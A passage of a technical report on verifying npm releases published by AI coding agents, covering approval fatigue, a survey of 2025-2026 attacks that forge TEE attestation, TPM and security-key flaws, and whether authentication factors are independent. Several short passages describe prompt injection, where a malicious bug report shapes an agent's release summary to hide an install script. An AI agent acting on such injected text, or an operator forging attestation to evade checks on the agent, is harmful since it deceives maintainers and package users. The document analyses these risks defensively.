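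The contributed drafts are more concrete, since anyone can read them and run Mastercard's sample code. But the April copy of Verifiable Intent was still version 0.1 and did not explain how to manage keys, enrol card providers or resolve disputes. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) announced in March that Mastercard would build Verifiable Intent into its Agent Pay service in the following months.

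EMVCo, which manages the specifications for chip cards, has drafted another framework and released it for feedback. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that it would let the parties to a card payment see what a consumer authorised an agent to do.

Businesses are adopting agent payments before this work is finished. Shikiar notes that Agent Pay already supports purchases by agents, and that Visa's data show such purchases moving from pilots to real use within a year. The authentication group's work is more relevant to npm, because the payment drafts don't define terms for source code, packages or releases.

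### Approval fatigue and misleading prompts

All these designs eventually ask a person for approval and assume that the answer reflects a considered decision. Ganesan acknowledges that repeated requests invite approval fatigue, in which people agree out of habit. The Agent Authenticator asks only about actions that the mandate lists and displays exactly what the person is signing. Ganesan concedes that whether people read such prompts carefully is a question for user studies, and the paper doesn't include one.

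The same uncertainty affects Omega's defence against one type of prompt injection, which was to ask the user for confirmation. Outside the laboratory, this defence works only if the user notices the problem and refuses.

A small calculation shows why repetition matters. Suppose the maintainer has a 5% chance of approving any one malicious request without thinking, and each request is independent of the others. The chance that she approves at least one of n requests is

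1 − 0.95ⁿ

For one request this is 5%, but for 20 it is 64%. The 5% is invented, and real people may become more suspicious or more careless after several strange requests. Either way, an attacker who can keep asking has a large advantage. Once she has refused an action, the signing program should block further requests for it until she lifts the block herself.

A coding agent may run hundreds of commands while fixing one bug, and if the maintainer had to approve each one, she would learn to stop reading them. The mandate can cover routine work so that she makes only one decision per release. But a broad mandate moves the risk to when she signs it, because she has to anticipate everything the agent might do under it in the next seven days.

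Misleading prompts need a different remedy because they can deceive even careful readers. If the agent writes the summary, a malicious bug report can influence the wording. The summary might mention a fix for a date-formatting bug and leave out a new script that runs on installation. npm should therefore generate the approval page itself from the file in the queue.

A prompt can also be accurate but useless. "Publish version 2.4.1" is accurate even if the release steals passwords, and adding the archive's hash wouldn't help a person notice the problem. A list of changes since version 2.4.0, with new dependencies and installation scripts at the top, would give the maintainer a fair chance of spotting the extra line if she read it, but her passkey signature would be valid whether or not she did.

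## Checking the attestation against published breaks

Suppose the server requesting to upload version 2.4.1 has passed every check so far. Its attestation report has a valid signature, the expected measurements and npm's nonce, and it commits to a secret from this connection. npm's conclusion still depends on the chip working as its maker intended. Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers published at least ten attacks that could make a verifier accept false evidence, and some worked on machines with current firmware.

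Many of the attacks require control of the hypervisor, the host software that runs a server's VMs. Some also require control of the BIOS, the motherboard firmware that starts the machine. A cloud provider controls both, and so does anyone who owns a server. The physical attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module. They also depend on the type of memory, which is DDR4 in older servers and DDR5 in newer ones. The relevant generations of AMD server processors are Zen 3 (EPYC 7003, or "Milan"), Zen 4 (EPYC 8004 and 9004) and Zen 5 (EPYC 9005).

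| Made public | Attack | Target | Access needed | Equipment | Could it forge reports? | Vendor response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Physical, plus the host software | About $50 | Yes | Out of scope |
| October 2025 | WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Physical, plus the host software | About $1,000 | Yes | Out of scope |
| October 2025 | RMPocalypse | SEV-SNP on Zen 3, 4 and 5 | Hypervisor | None | Yes | Patches sent to server makers by October 2025 |
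| October 2025 | TEE.fail | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Physical, plus the host software | Under $1,000 | Yes on Intel; on AMD it read keys inside a VM | Out of scope |
| April 2026 | Fabricked | SEV-SNP, tested on Zen 5 | Hypervisor and BIOS | None | Yes | Patches in November and December 2025 |
| May 2026 | BreakFAST | SEV-SNP, tested on Zen 4 and 5 | Hypervisor | None | Yes | Patches in November and December 2025 |
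| May 2026 | MilanLaunchy with BadFuse | SEV-SNP on Zen 3 | Host software and stored firmware | None | Yes, for any firmware version | AMD saw no need to act on BadFuse |
| June 2026 | Staleus | SEV-SNP, tested on Zen 4 and 5 | Hypervisor | None | Yes, by changing a VM's attestation data | Patches in November and December 2025 |
| September 2026 | DDRop | TDX, SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Brief physical access, plus the host software | $159 in parts | Yes, on TDX | Disclosure coordinated with Intel and AMD |
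| November 2026 | Mior | SEV-SNP, tested on Zen 5 | Hypervisor, BIOS and an add-in device | A graphics card or similar | Yes | SEV firmware in August 2026, platform firmware planned for December |
| November 2026 | Skyfall | SEV-SNP | Hypervisor | None | No, it reads data | Microcode in August 2026, platform firmware planned for November |

An attacker who steals the key that signs attestation reports can forge them on any computer, including one with no TEE. An attacker without the key can instead change the stored measurement before the genuine hardware signs it. The signature is then genuine, but the attacker needs the compromised machine for each forgery.

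In both cases, the forged report still carries the identity of a chip the attacker has had access to, so an attacker who breaks a server at home can't use it to impersonate a particular chip in Google's data centre. This makes it useful to know who owns which chips.

### Attacks on the memory

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues spent under $1,000 on second-hand parts to build equipment for attacking a server's memory. Earlier work they cite put the price of such equipment at around $170,000, and people who relied on TEEs used to take some comfort from that expense.

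The attack only observes the traffic between processor and memory. That traffic is encrypted, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value, so an observer can recognise repeats. The researchers used this to recover a key from a single signing operation on an Intel machine whose attestation status was fully up to date. With that key, they could sign any SGX or TDX report they liked. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with a microcode update.

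On AMD Zen 5, the researchers recovered a signing key that ordinary software was using inside a confidential VM. Ciphertext hiding was enabled, which stops the hypervisor from viewing a VM's encrypted memory but doesn't stop someone from intercepting traffic on the memory bus. The researchers did not extract AMD's attestation key, so their work doesn't show that TEE.fail can forge an SEV-SNP report. For a coding agent, though, the key inside the VM could be the one that signs its uploads.

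According to SecurityWeek, the type of memory matters because WireTap and Battering RAM worked only with DDR4, while TEE.fail worked on the DDR5 servers that run the newest confidential VMs.

TEE.fail also undermines GPU attestation, although it does not break the GPU itself. A verifier usually relies on the processor's report to confirm that the GPU and processor are in the same machine. An attacker with a stolen Intel key can forge that report, so Chuang and colleagues could present an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. The researchers say in The Hacker News' *New TEE.fail Side-Channel Attack* (2025) that attackers could then run AI workloads without any TEE protection. npm would receive an attestation for an approved model on a confidential GPU, while the operator could be running any model on an ordinary machine.

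*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) goes further because it changes what is in memory. Its interposer drops selected writes, so the processor later reads old data as if it were new. Memory encryption on large servers doesn't detect this, because old data still decrypts correctly. The parts cost $159 per device when the team built ten, not counting labour or research.

According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the researchers describe DDRop as the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. Earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice. DDRop runs at full speed, takes minutes to install, and needs no physical access afterwards.

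De Meulemeester and colleagues demonstrated two results on TDX that matter for attestation:

- An attacker can start a VM containing any software and replace its launch measurement with that of a trusted VM. Intel's hardware then signs a valid report with the false measurement. This works in both of TDX's memory-integrity modes.
- An attacker can switch somebody else's VM into debug mode, copy its memory and put everything back. Each attempt has a 50% chance of setting the debug flag, and the VM's attestation looks normal afterwards. This works only in the default mode.

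The stronger mode would therefore help the package's maintainer, who runs an agent on a rented server and wants to keep the agent's keys private. It would not protect npm from an operator who forges the measurement of their own VM.

### Attacks by a malicious host

The other attacks in the table don't need an interposer. They are a bigger problem for AMD because SEV-SNP is designed to protect a VM from a malicious hypervisor.

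SEV-SNP keeps a table recording who owns each page of memory and what they may do with it. The Secure Processor sets this table up when the host turns SEV-SNP on. The table is itself in ordinary memory, so it has to protect itself, but it can't do so for a moment at the start. *RMPocalypse* (2025) showed that a hypervisor could use that moment to corrupt the table with a single eight-byte write. The attack worked every time on all three generations. The researchers forged attestation values, turned on debug mode, and read and changed the memory of protected VMs.

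SecurityWeek reports that AMD had sent patches to server makers by the time of publication. Between April and November 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich published four more ways to achieve similar results.

In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde interfered with the connections inside the processor so that some of the Secure Processor's writes to the table never arrived. The attack requires control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, which AMD's threat model treats as untrusted, but not physical access. Uko's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* reports that the researchers confirmed the attack on Zen 5 and that AMD issued patches for Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5.

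An attacker needs only control of the hypervisor to carry out BreakFAST. Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, in *BREAKFAST*, made the Secure Processor change protected settings for the attacker. They forged attestation and enabled debug mode with a 100% success rate, in 1 to 25 milliseconds. According to the attack's web page, *BreakFAST* (2026), they tested an EPYC 9334 and an EPYC 9135, and AMD accepted the flaw as within its threat model.

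In *Staleus*, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) made the Secure Processor work from out-of-date memory, which let them change the protected record that holds a VM's measurement and debug setting. They report a 100% success rate on an EPYC 9124 and an EPYC 9135.

*Mior* (2026) describes the newest break, a software-only attack that leaves part of the memory protection switched off while the Secure Processor's start-up checks still pass. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) gives the details. The researchers turned on debugging and used it to read and write a protected VM's memory in all 1,000 attempts. In a separate test, they copied a harmless VM's measurement into a malicious VM, whose reports then described the harmless software. They used one EPYC 9135 and think Zen 3 and Zen 4 may also be affected, but had no such machines to test.

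The fix for Fabricked does not stop Mior. AMD lists SEV firmware for Mior dated 12 August, but it planned to give server makers the platform firmware only in December. A server fully patched against the spring's attacks may therefore still be vulnerable to Mior.

#### How serious AMD considers them

AMD and the researchers disagree about how hard some of these attacks are. In *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access*, its advisory on Staleus, AMD writes that practical exploitation depends on a race condition with precise timing, and scores the severity at 4.0 out of 10. AMD also attributes RMPocalypse to a race condition, according to *Security Center*, a list of advisories from the server maker MiTAC Computing, but the researchers call that attack deterministic. Both descriptions may be accurate, because an attack can depend on timing in principle and still succeed every time for someone who controls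 the whole machine. For npm, the measured success rate is more useful than whether the attack depends on timing in principle.

The severity scores are a poor guide to which patches a verifier should require. AMD gave Fabricked a score of 5.9, counting only damage to integrity, although the researchers could also read a VM's memory. One of the two flaws behind BreakFAST scored 8.5. If npm required patches only for flaws that score 7 or more, the usual threshold for "high" severity, it would still accept servers vulnerable to Fabricked and Staleus.

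Checking the debug flag doesn't help much either. It detects a VM that was started in debug mode, but in these attacks the VM starts normally and the host changes the setting later.

#### Skyfall and StackWarp

Skyfall is a separate case because it reads data and doesn't forge reports. *SKYFALL* describes how privileged software can recover data left behind in an AMD processor's cache, including the state of a protected VM. The Hacker News reports that the team recovered a disk-encryption key from a test VM after changing the VM's kernel to pause while the key was in the processor's registers. In a real attack, the hypervisor would have to step through the VM to reach that moment. An agent's signing key could leak the same way if the VM handles it in software.

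*StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues) shows that an attacker can interfere with a VM's program while it runs, on every generation from Zen 1 to Zen 5. The VM's launch measurement would still be correct, since the approved software did load, but it would not show what the program did afterwards.

#### Why Intel has fewer rows

All the software attacks in the table target AMD, but this doesn't show that Intel's TDX resists them. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to examine both companies' checks on the processor's internal connections, but found that Intel's were proprietary and undocumented, and chose AMD because it publishes more of its code. Staleus does not apply to TDX, which has no separate processor of the same kind at its root, but it is not known whether something like BreakFAST would work there. The table alone is therefore a poor reason for a verifier to switch to Intel, since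 the lack of software attacks on TDX may partly reflect how little of Intel's design researchers can examine.

### Why a current version number did not suffice on EPYC Milan

A verifier can protect itself against most of these flaws by requiring recent firmware. An AMD chip's signing key depends on its firmware version, and old firmware can't derive the key for a newer version, but this protection fails on Milan.

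In 2021, AMD disclosed a flaw in how Milan's Secure Processor decrypts its firmware, without giving technical details. Shen and Qin worked out how to exploit it. Their attack, MilanLaunchy, runs the attacker's code on the Secure Processor. The attacker must control the host and be able to replace the firmware stored on the motherboard. The server's remote-management controller can replace that firmware without anyone opening the case.

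Because the attack uses old firmware, the chip should be able to sign only as a machine with old firmware, and a careful verifier would reject it. BadFuse removes that limit by extracting the chip's secret root seed, from which an attacker can calculate the key for any firmware version.

The forged report then passes every check on the version. AMD supplies a certificate for the chip at the claimed version, the signature matches it, and the version numbers in the report and the certificate agree. Meta changed WhatsApp's client to read the version from the certificate, but that change does not detect this forgery.

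Updating the server doesn't solve the problem, because the flawed code is fixed permanently in the chip and doesn't prevent a return to older firmware. An attacker could also extract the seed, restore the latest firmware and keep the seed for later. A verifier can't tell whether somebody did this to a particular chip, perhaps before its present owner bought it.

Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack on EPYC 7413 processors. They reported MilanLaunchy to AMD in January 2026 and BadFuse on 8 April. On 29 April, AMD replied that it saw no need for action on BadFuse, because the attack depends on MilanLaunchy, which exploits a flaw that AMD had already disclosed.

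BadFuse defeats AMD's remedy for the older flaw, which was to let verifiers see which firmware a machine runs. The attack does start from a known flaw, but knowing about the flaw doesn't help a verifier that can no longer detect it.

Shen and Qin suggest that future chips derive the key from the firmware's contents as well as its version number, so that altered firmware would get a different key. AMD would then lose some flexibility, including an updated machine's ability to sign under its previous version.

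A later AMD advisory, *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), shows a milder form of the same problem. It credits a report from Shen and covers several generations of EPYC. The Milan patch did not change the bootloader's version number, so a verifier can't use that number to tell whether a server has the patch. AMD instead lists a bit in the platform information, which a verifier would have to know to check.

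### TPMs, security keys and phones

Device-bound keys have their own history of breaks, and some of the affected devices are still in use.

TPM-Fail, published in 2019, recovered private keys from Intel's firmware TPM and an STMicroelectronics chip by measuring how long signatures took. Both companies released fixes, so it now mainly affects machines that haven't been updated. In 2023, faulTPM extracted secrets from AMD's firmware TPM by disturbing the processor's power supply. The attack takes a few hours of physical access, and a firmware update can't easily prevent it. Shen and Qin note that earlier researchers had used similar techniques to extract attestation secrets from AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 3.

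EUCLEAK (2024) targeted security keys, including the YubiKey 5. An attacker with the key in hand and about €10,000 of equipment could recover a private key from the chip's electromagnetic emissions. Yubico replaced the flawed code in firmware 5.7, but older YubiKeys can't be updated and remain vulnerable. If the maintainer approves releases with one, the practical risk is that someone takes it, copies it and returns it before she notices. A service that checks attestation when she registers the key can refuse affected models.

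Android phones have a different weakness. Manufacturers traditionally installed the same attestation key in large batches of phones so that the key wouldn't identify one owner. If such a key leaks, software on any computer can use it to pass as a phone from that batch. Google publishes a list of revoked keys and has moved newer phones to certificates that it issues over the internet and replaces regularly. A verifier has to download the list to stop accepting leaked keys, but it will then also reject honest owners of phones from the same batch.

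The most relevant TPM flaws are two recent ones that Intel's researchers found in the Trusted Computing Group's reference code. The group publishes the TPM standard, and manufacturers base their products on its code. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* scores the flaws at 8.5 and 8.3. Either could let an attacker with administrator rights pass off a false attestation key as one held in the TPM.

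This affects the registration of an agent's key, which relies on the encrypted challenge described earlier. If an intruder can answer it without a TPM that holds the attestation key, npm will accept a key stored in an ordinary file as one held inside a chip, and the intruder could then copy that key anywhere. Most of AMD's patches for its firmware TPMs date from May to August 2026. Keys that a service registered before the update are worth rechecking, because patching the TPM doesn't invalidate a false certificate that somebody has already obtained.

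*AMD and Winbond vulnerabilities let attackers brute-force BitLocker PINs* (Ferreira, late November 2026) reports flaws that weaken a TPM's limit on PIN guesses, cutting the time needed to try every six-digit PIN from 19 years to 20 days. Affected AMD machines probably need new BIOS files, while those with vulnerable Winbond memory chips need new hardware. The report concerns disk encryption on stolen PCs, not forged attestation, but it is a reason not to treat a short PIN as strong protection just because a TPM enforces it.

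### Are physical attacks out of scope?

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because SEV-SNP's threat model excludes physical attacks. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel takes the same view.

This position has a reasonable engineering argument behind it. Intel's older SGX for personal computers protected memory more strongly, but covered only 512 MB. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel moved to weaker encryption to support up to 1 TB. Running a large language model inside a TEE requires that larger capacity. Data centres also have guards, locks and cameras, so a chip maker can fairly say that physical security is the building owner's job.

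De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, whose staff have access to the building. A technician or contractor could install an interposer during a brief visit, someone could add one while the server is in transit, or a government could compel the provider to grant access. A customer who relies on the provider to prevent all of this is trusting it again, at least to secure the hardware.

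Chuang and colleagues also point out that several blockchain networks let anyone join with their own server, requiring only a valid attestation report. The operators whom attestation was supposed to keep honest therefore had physical access to the servers. The researchers broke the guarantees of one such network, BuilderNet, and of applications built with dstack, a toolkit for running software in TDX.

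Which of these situations applies to npm depends on who owns the server. If the agent runs at a large cloud provider, the vendors' exclusion is fairly harmless, because a dishonest operator has no access to the hardware and would need an accomplice inside the data centre. That is a lot of effort for one package, especially when the TanStack attackers only needed to get code running on a build machine.

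If the operator owns the server, the exclusion leaves out the main threat. The operator has unlimited time with the machine, complete control of its software and a possible motive, such as using a cheaper model than the approved one. The operator can also easily afford a $159 device. In that case, npm should give the report little more weight than the operator's own statement about what the server runs.

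The boundary between physical and software attacks is also less clear than the vendors suggest. AMD describes the flaw in its August 2026 advisory as requiring physical access, but patched it as an extra precaution. Shen and Qin replaced a server's stored firmware through its management controller, and they count this as software access. A provider's administrator could do the same remotely.

### What a verifier can do

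#### Set minimum firmware versions

This is the most effective measure against the attacks that AMD has patched. In RMPocalypse, Fabricked, BreakFAST, Staleus and Mior, the attacker changes a VM's measurement or settings but doesn't obtain the signing keys of newer firmware, so the attacker can't make an unpatched machine look patched.

The minimum has to cover several numbers, because AMD gives each firmware component its own version. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), the advisory on Fabricked, and AMD (2026), the advisory on BreakFAST, list these values:

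| Processors | Needed against Fabricked | Needed against BreakFAST |
|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7003 (Zen 3, Milan) | SEV firmware 29 or later, and the mitigation bit that AMD lists as 4 | The same |
| EPYC 8004 and 9004 (Zen 4) | SEV firmware 28 or later | Bootloader 12 or later |
| EPYC 9005 (Zen 5) | SEV firmware 5 or later | Secure Processor's operating system 2 or later |

The verifier has to check both the SEV firmware and bootloader versions, even though the same firmware packages fix both attacks on Zen 4 and Zen 5. Shen and Qin explain that an operator can load new SEV firmware into a running server without replacing the rest. A Zen 4 server could then show SEV firmware 28 while its bootloader is still too old to stop BreakFAST. The verifier also has to identify the processor before it compares version numbers, because version 5 is current on one generation and badly out of date on another.

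Someone has to keep these values up to date. AMD gave server makers the Fabricked fixes between 26 November and 15 December 2025 and published the flaw on 14 April 2026, which left about four months to install them. A verifier that raised its minimum in December would have rejected many legitimate servers whose makers hadn't yet released a BIOS update. A verifier that waited until April would have accepted vulnerable servers for four months, although few people knew about the flaw then. Waiting for publication seems better for most packages, as long as npm raises the minimum the day the flaw is published.

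Mior is less reassuring because it was published before the planned date for the platform firmware fix. Until cloud providers install the fix, npm can either accept that a malicious host could forge an SEV-SNP report or stop relying on SEV-SNP for its most important packages.

#### Check for revoked keys

If Intel learns that someone extracted a machine's key with TEE.fail, it can revoke that machine's certificate, and verifiers with an up-to-date revocation list will reject further reports signed with the key. But Intel has no reason to investigate if the attacker uses the key without drawing attention. Revocation also doesn't prevent DDRop's false measurements, which don't involve a stolen key. Intel could revoke the certificate of a machine that it knows has an interposer, but the owner could move the interposer to another machine.

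#### Refuse affected chips

No setting makes Milan's reports reliable against BadFuse. A cautious verifier can reject Milan chips altogether or accept only those whose history it knows. Either rule is easy to apply because the report and its certificates identify the processor. But either would burden operators who rent Milan servers, most of whom will have done nothing wrong. npm could apply such a rule only to packages with millions of users and let hobby projects publish from any machine that passes the other checks.

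#### Ask who has physical access

Chuang and colleagues report that several TEE networks responded to their attack by checking a server's location or accepting only listed processors. Proof of Cloud and TEE Anchor, described earlier, are ways of doing this. Such a check can exclude a machine in the operator's spare room, which is the easiest to attack with an interposer, but it can't rule out a dishonest technician in an approved building or an interposer that arrived with the server.

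It also doesn't help against the software attacks when the provider is the attacker, since the provider controls the hypervisor of every machine on the list.

For version 2.4.1, npm might apply these measures as follows. A report from a Zen 5 server at a known cloud provider, with versions above both minimums, is good evidence even if the operator may be dishonest. Until the Mior fix arrives, it is weaker evidence if the provider may be dishonest. If the same report comes from a server in the operator's office, npm should assume the operator could have forged it. A report from a Milan server proves little unless npm trusts everyone who has owned or administered the machine, however new its firmware appears.

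## Judging whether the factors are independent

Before publishing version 2.4.1, npm could require an attestation report, a signature from a device-bound key, a passkey approval and a log tied to the report. These four checks add little security over a single check if an adversary can defeat them all at once.

Two checks are independent if defeating one doesn't make the other easier to defeat. Independence can hold in only one direction. Someone who takes over the maintainer's laptop may be able to reach her phone through an account that both devices use, while a thief with her locked phone may find the laptop no easier to break into.

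Checks that use different kinds of evidence aren't necessarily independent. If an attestation report, an agent's signature and a log entry all come from one server, the server's owner may be able to falsify all three.

### Rules for payments and government logins

EU payment law explicitly requires authentication factors to be independent. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) makes banks and other payment providers check at least two elements, which it classes as knowledge (such as a password), possession (such as a phone) or inherence (such as a fingerprint). Some cases, such as small payments, are exempt. Under Article 9 (September 2023 version), providers must ensure that a breach of one element doesn't make the others unreliable.

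Article 9 still lets a customer use a single phone for both elements, but the provider must then reduce the risk from a compromise of that phone. It must use separate secure execution environments, make sure that neither the customer nor anyone else has altered the phone or its software, and limit the damage if somebody has. These measures make it harder to defeat both elements together, but an attacker who gets past them still obtains both.

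The regulation also covers error messages. When a remote payment attempt fails, nobody should be able to tell which element was wrong. Suppose a bank asks for a four-digit PIN and a six-digit code. An attacker who has to guess both together faces 10 billion combinations. If the error message reveals when the PIN is right, the attacker can find the PIN first and then the code, in at most 1.01 million guesses. The regulation's limit of five consecutive failures makes either search impractical on one account, but the leak still makes the two elements easier to guess because they can be attacked separately.

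US government guidance also allows both channels to be on one device. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of SP 800-63B-4, covers "out-of-band" authentication, in which a service reaches the user over a second channel, for example by sending a code to her phone. The second channel counts as separate even if it ends on the device she is logging in from, as long as the device doesn't leak information between the channels without her participation. Malware that controls the whole device can read both channels, so the condition fails when a second channel would be most useful.

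In its list of threats, NIST states that nobody should be able to use one factor to obtain another. For example, a password must not be enough to get a new list of one-time codes. NIST also describes the replacement of lost authenticators as the weak point of many systems. If anyone who can read the maintainer's email can replace her passkey, her approval is only as secure as her email, and no attestation report would show this.

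Both sets of rules are about people. An agent has no memory or fingerprint separate from its machine. Its password is a file on the server, and its key is in the server's chip. Every element the agent can present therefore depends on the same server, so an independent check has to come from another machine, another organisation or a person.

### A common cause in numbers

Let c be the chance that some common cause defeats both checks, and let p1 and p2 be the chances that each check fails separately when there is no common cause. Then

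P(all fail) = c + (1 − c) × p1 × p2

The numbers below are only illustrative:

| Situation | Common cause (c) | Separate failure of each check | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent checks | 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| The same checks with a common cause | 0.2% | 1% | 0.21% |
| Each check made ten times more reliable | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.20% |
| A third check with the same common cause | 0.2% | 1% | 0.20% |
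| Two checks with half the common cause | 0.1% | 1% | 0.11% |

A common cause with a 1 in 500 chance of defeating both checks makes total failure 21 times as likely. Improving the checks or adding a third then hardly helps, while halving the chance of the common cause almost halves the risk.

With c at 0.2%, each check fails about 1.2% of the time overall. If npm learns that one has failed, the chance that the other has failed too is 0.21 ÷ 1.2, or about 17.5%. If the checks were independent, it would be 1%.

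The formula also assumes that npm requires both checks. If the operator can pass either of two independent checks, an attacker needs to defeat only one, and the chance of failure rises to 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. Account recovery often creates this situation by letting someone replace a strong check with a weaker one.

When an adversary acts deliberately, c doesn't depend only on chance. A value of 0.2% might mean that one operator in 500 is dishonest and able to falsify both checks. The risk is then 100% with that operator and 0.01% with the other 499, so the average doesn't describe the risk with any of them. npm also can't measure c from past failures, because attackers change their methods once an easier one appears.

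It is more useful to compare the cost of defeating the factors separately with the cost of defeating them together. Suppose an attacker would need $5,000 to defeat the attestation and $10,000 to defeat the approval, but could spend $3,000 to take over a laptop that handles both. Adding a third check on that laptop, which would take another $10,000 to defeat separately, raises the total for separate attacks from $15,000 to $25,000, but the attacker can still defeat all three by taking over the laptop for $3,000.

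### What malware does to a second factor

*An extensive formal analysis of multi-factor authentication protocols* (Jacomme and Kremer, 2018) tests which combinations of attacks defeat common second factors. It assumes that the attacker already has the user's password, then adds different powers, such as reading the keyboard, controlling the computer's connections, phishing the user, or imitating the location, browser and other details that a service uses to recognise a computer. It also considers users who approve requests without reading them.

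ProVerif, the prover that other researchers later used on attested TLS, checked 6,172 scenarios in eight minutes. In these results, "holds" means that every login the service accepted was one the user had requested:

| What the attacker can exploit, besides the password | Code sent to a phone | Yes/no prompt on a phone, showing the computer's details | USB security key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | Holds | Holds | Holds |
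| Phishing | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| A keylogger on the computer | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| A user who doesn't compare the details | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| Phishing, while imitating the computer's details | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| Full control of the computer's keyboard and USB ports | Fails | Fails only for later logins that skip the second factor | Fails |
| Control of the second device | Fails | Fails | Fails |

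A keylogger can capture the code because the user types it into the infected computer. The USB key resists phishing because its signature includes the site's address, but malware on the computer it is plugged into can send it the attacker's login to approve. Each login still requires the user to press the key's button, but the key has no screen, so she can't see what she is approving and may press again if nothing seems to happen.

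Jacomme and Kremer consider the phone independent of the infected computer, but the phone's prompt protects a user only if she reads it. A simple yes/no prompt that didn't show details of the computer logging in failed even when the attacker had only the password. The attacker had to log in at the same moment as the user and block some network messages, and Jacomme and Kremer reproduced this attack in practice.

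Google tried to prevent careless approval by showing a number on the computer and asking the user to pick it from three on her phone. In the formal analysis, this method remained secure even when the user didn't compare the numbers, but the model left out the possibility of a correct guess. A careless user who picks at random approves an attacker's login one time in three. NIST doesn't accept choosing from a list because the user might guess correctly. It requires the user to transfer a secret from one channel to the other, for example by typing a code, though it doesn't consider this resistant to phishing.

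Another weakness matters more for package releases. The protocols confirmed that the user wanted to log in, but not which kind of login. An attacker who controlled the connection could change a one-time login into one that marked the computer as trusted, so the service would stop asking for the second factor. Displaying the requested action on the phone stopped the attacks that relied only on this substitution. *FIDO2 With Two Displays* (2022) follows the same advice by adding verification of the transaction data, so that the user confirms a particular transaction and not just a login.

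EU law has a similar requirement for payments, called dynamic linking. The authentication code must be specific to the amount and the recipient, and changing either must invalidate the code. The payment provider must also protect the information shown to the customer. The equivalent for npm is an approval tied to the archive's hash, with a trustworthy description of the archive on the screen.

These protocols are old, and Google may have changed its versions since. In the journal version of the study, Jacomme and Kremer (2021) demonstrated the attacks in a laboratory, so the attacks are not just artefacts of the model. But the model treats malware on the phone and malware on the computer as separate conditions, and doesn't include an attacker who moves from one device to the other.

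### When the phone and the computer share an account

Banks adopted phone codes because malware on a PC couldn't read them. *How Anywhere Computing Just Killed Your Phone-Based Two-Factor Authentication* (Konoth, van der Veen and Bos, 2016) showed that synchronising the phone and PC had removed this separation. It demonstrated attacks on Android and iOS in which an attacker who controlled the PC's browser could intercept one-time codes sent to the phone.

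According to VUSec, the researchers' group, an attacker who controlled the browser in the Android version could use the victim's Google account to install an app on the phone. Criminals who wanted payment codes had previously needed another way to get malware onto the phone. The victim still had to open a certain web page, but the attacker could arrange this through the same account.

The researchers found the problem in 2014, reported it to Google and demonstrated it to banks in February 2015. According to VUSec, Google saw no security issue and was unwilling to change the feature. VUSec proposed having users confirm each installation on the phone itself. It also suggested using separate accounts on the phone and the PC, which would work, though few people would want to do it.

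Current phones may well resist this attack, but shared accounts still create the same kind of dependence. If the maintainer's passkey syncs from her phone to her laptop, malware on the laptop may be able to use the copy there, so approving on the phone gives little more protection than approving on the laptop. A device-bound passkey prevents this, as long as nobody can use the laptop to register a replacement.

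Login settings can also make the factors less independent. Jacomme and Kremer noted in 2018 that some websites, including GitHub, let a logged-in user turn off the second factor without using it. Anyone who took over an open session could therefore turn off the second factor.

### Who controls each channel

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, the separate signing program described earlier, is a good test case because its threat model is explicit. Ganesan excludes four adversaries: someone with administrator or kernel rights on a developer's machine, someone who physically attacks the secure hardware, someone who compromises the company's identity provider (its central login service), and someone who knowingly approves something harmful.

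The design excludes administrators, physical attackers and compromised identity providers, each of which could interfere with several channels at once. These exclusions include the most likely causes of the channels failing together, so a service that uses the design has to consider them itself.

#### Agent and approval on one laptop

The agent, the signing program and the maintainer's approval can all be on one developer's laptop. Ganesan argues that the design still protects against malware that has only the maintainer's ordinary user rights.

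An intruder with administrator rights can alter the signing program, the log it writes and the window that describes the release. They can't produce the maintainer's fingerprint, but they can wait for her to approve a routine release and submit a different request, which her fingerprint then authorises.

#### Approval on a separate phone

When the maintainer approves a request on a phone, the laptop no longer controls the screen where she reads it. In Ganesan's design, however, the laptop still supplies the summary shown on the phone.

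An intruder who has altered the signing program could send the phone a harmless summary with the hash of a different action. To prevent this, trustworthy software on the phone should compute the hash from the details it displays.

Better still, npm could send the request directly to the phone. The intruder would then have to compromise the phone too, or persuade the maintainer to approve a malicious release that npm had described accurately. NIST defines an out-of-band device as one that opens its own channel to the service, which is the property needed here, although passkeys come under different NIST rules.

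#### A cloud TEE whose operator owns the server

In the cloud, the Agent Authenticator releases the agent's keys only to an environment with the expected measurements. Ganesan considers an attacker who controls the software image but not the hardware. If that attacker changes the image, the measurements no longer match and the Agent Authenticator does not release the keys.

The protection is much weaker if the operator owns the server, because the operator then has the physical access that the threat model excludes. Researchers have shown that physical attacks can forge measurements or read keys from a TEE's memory. If such an attack succeeds, the operator may be able to run a different agent, sign with the approved agent's key and write a matching log. npm would then receive three pieces of evidence that agree because the operator produced all of them.

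Keeping the log's latest hash outside the server, as Ganesan proposes, doesn't help if the entries were false from the start.

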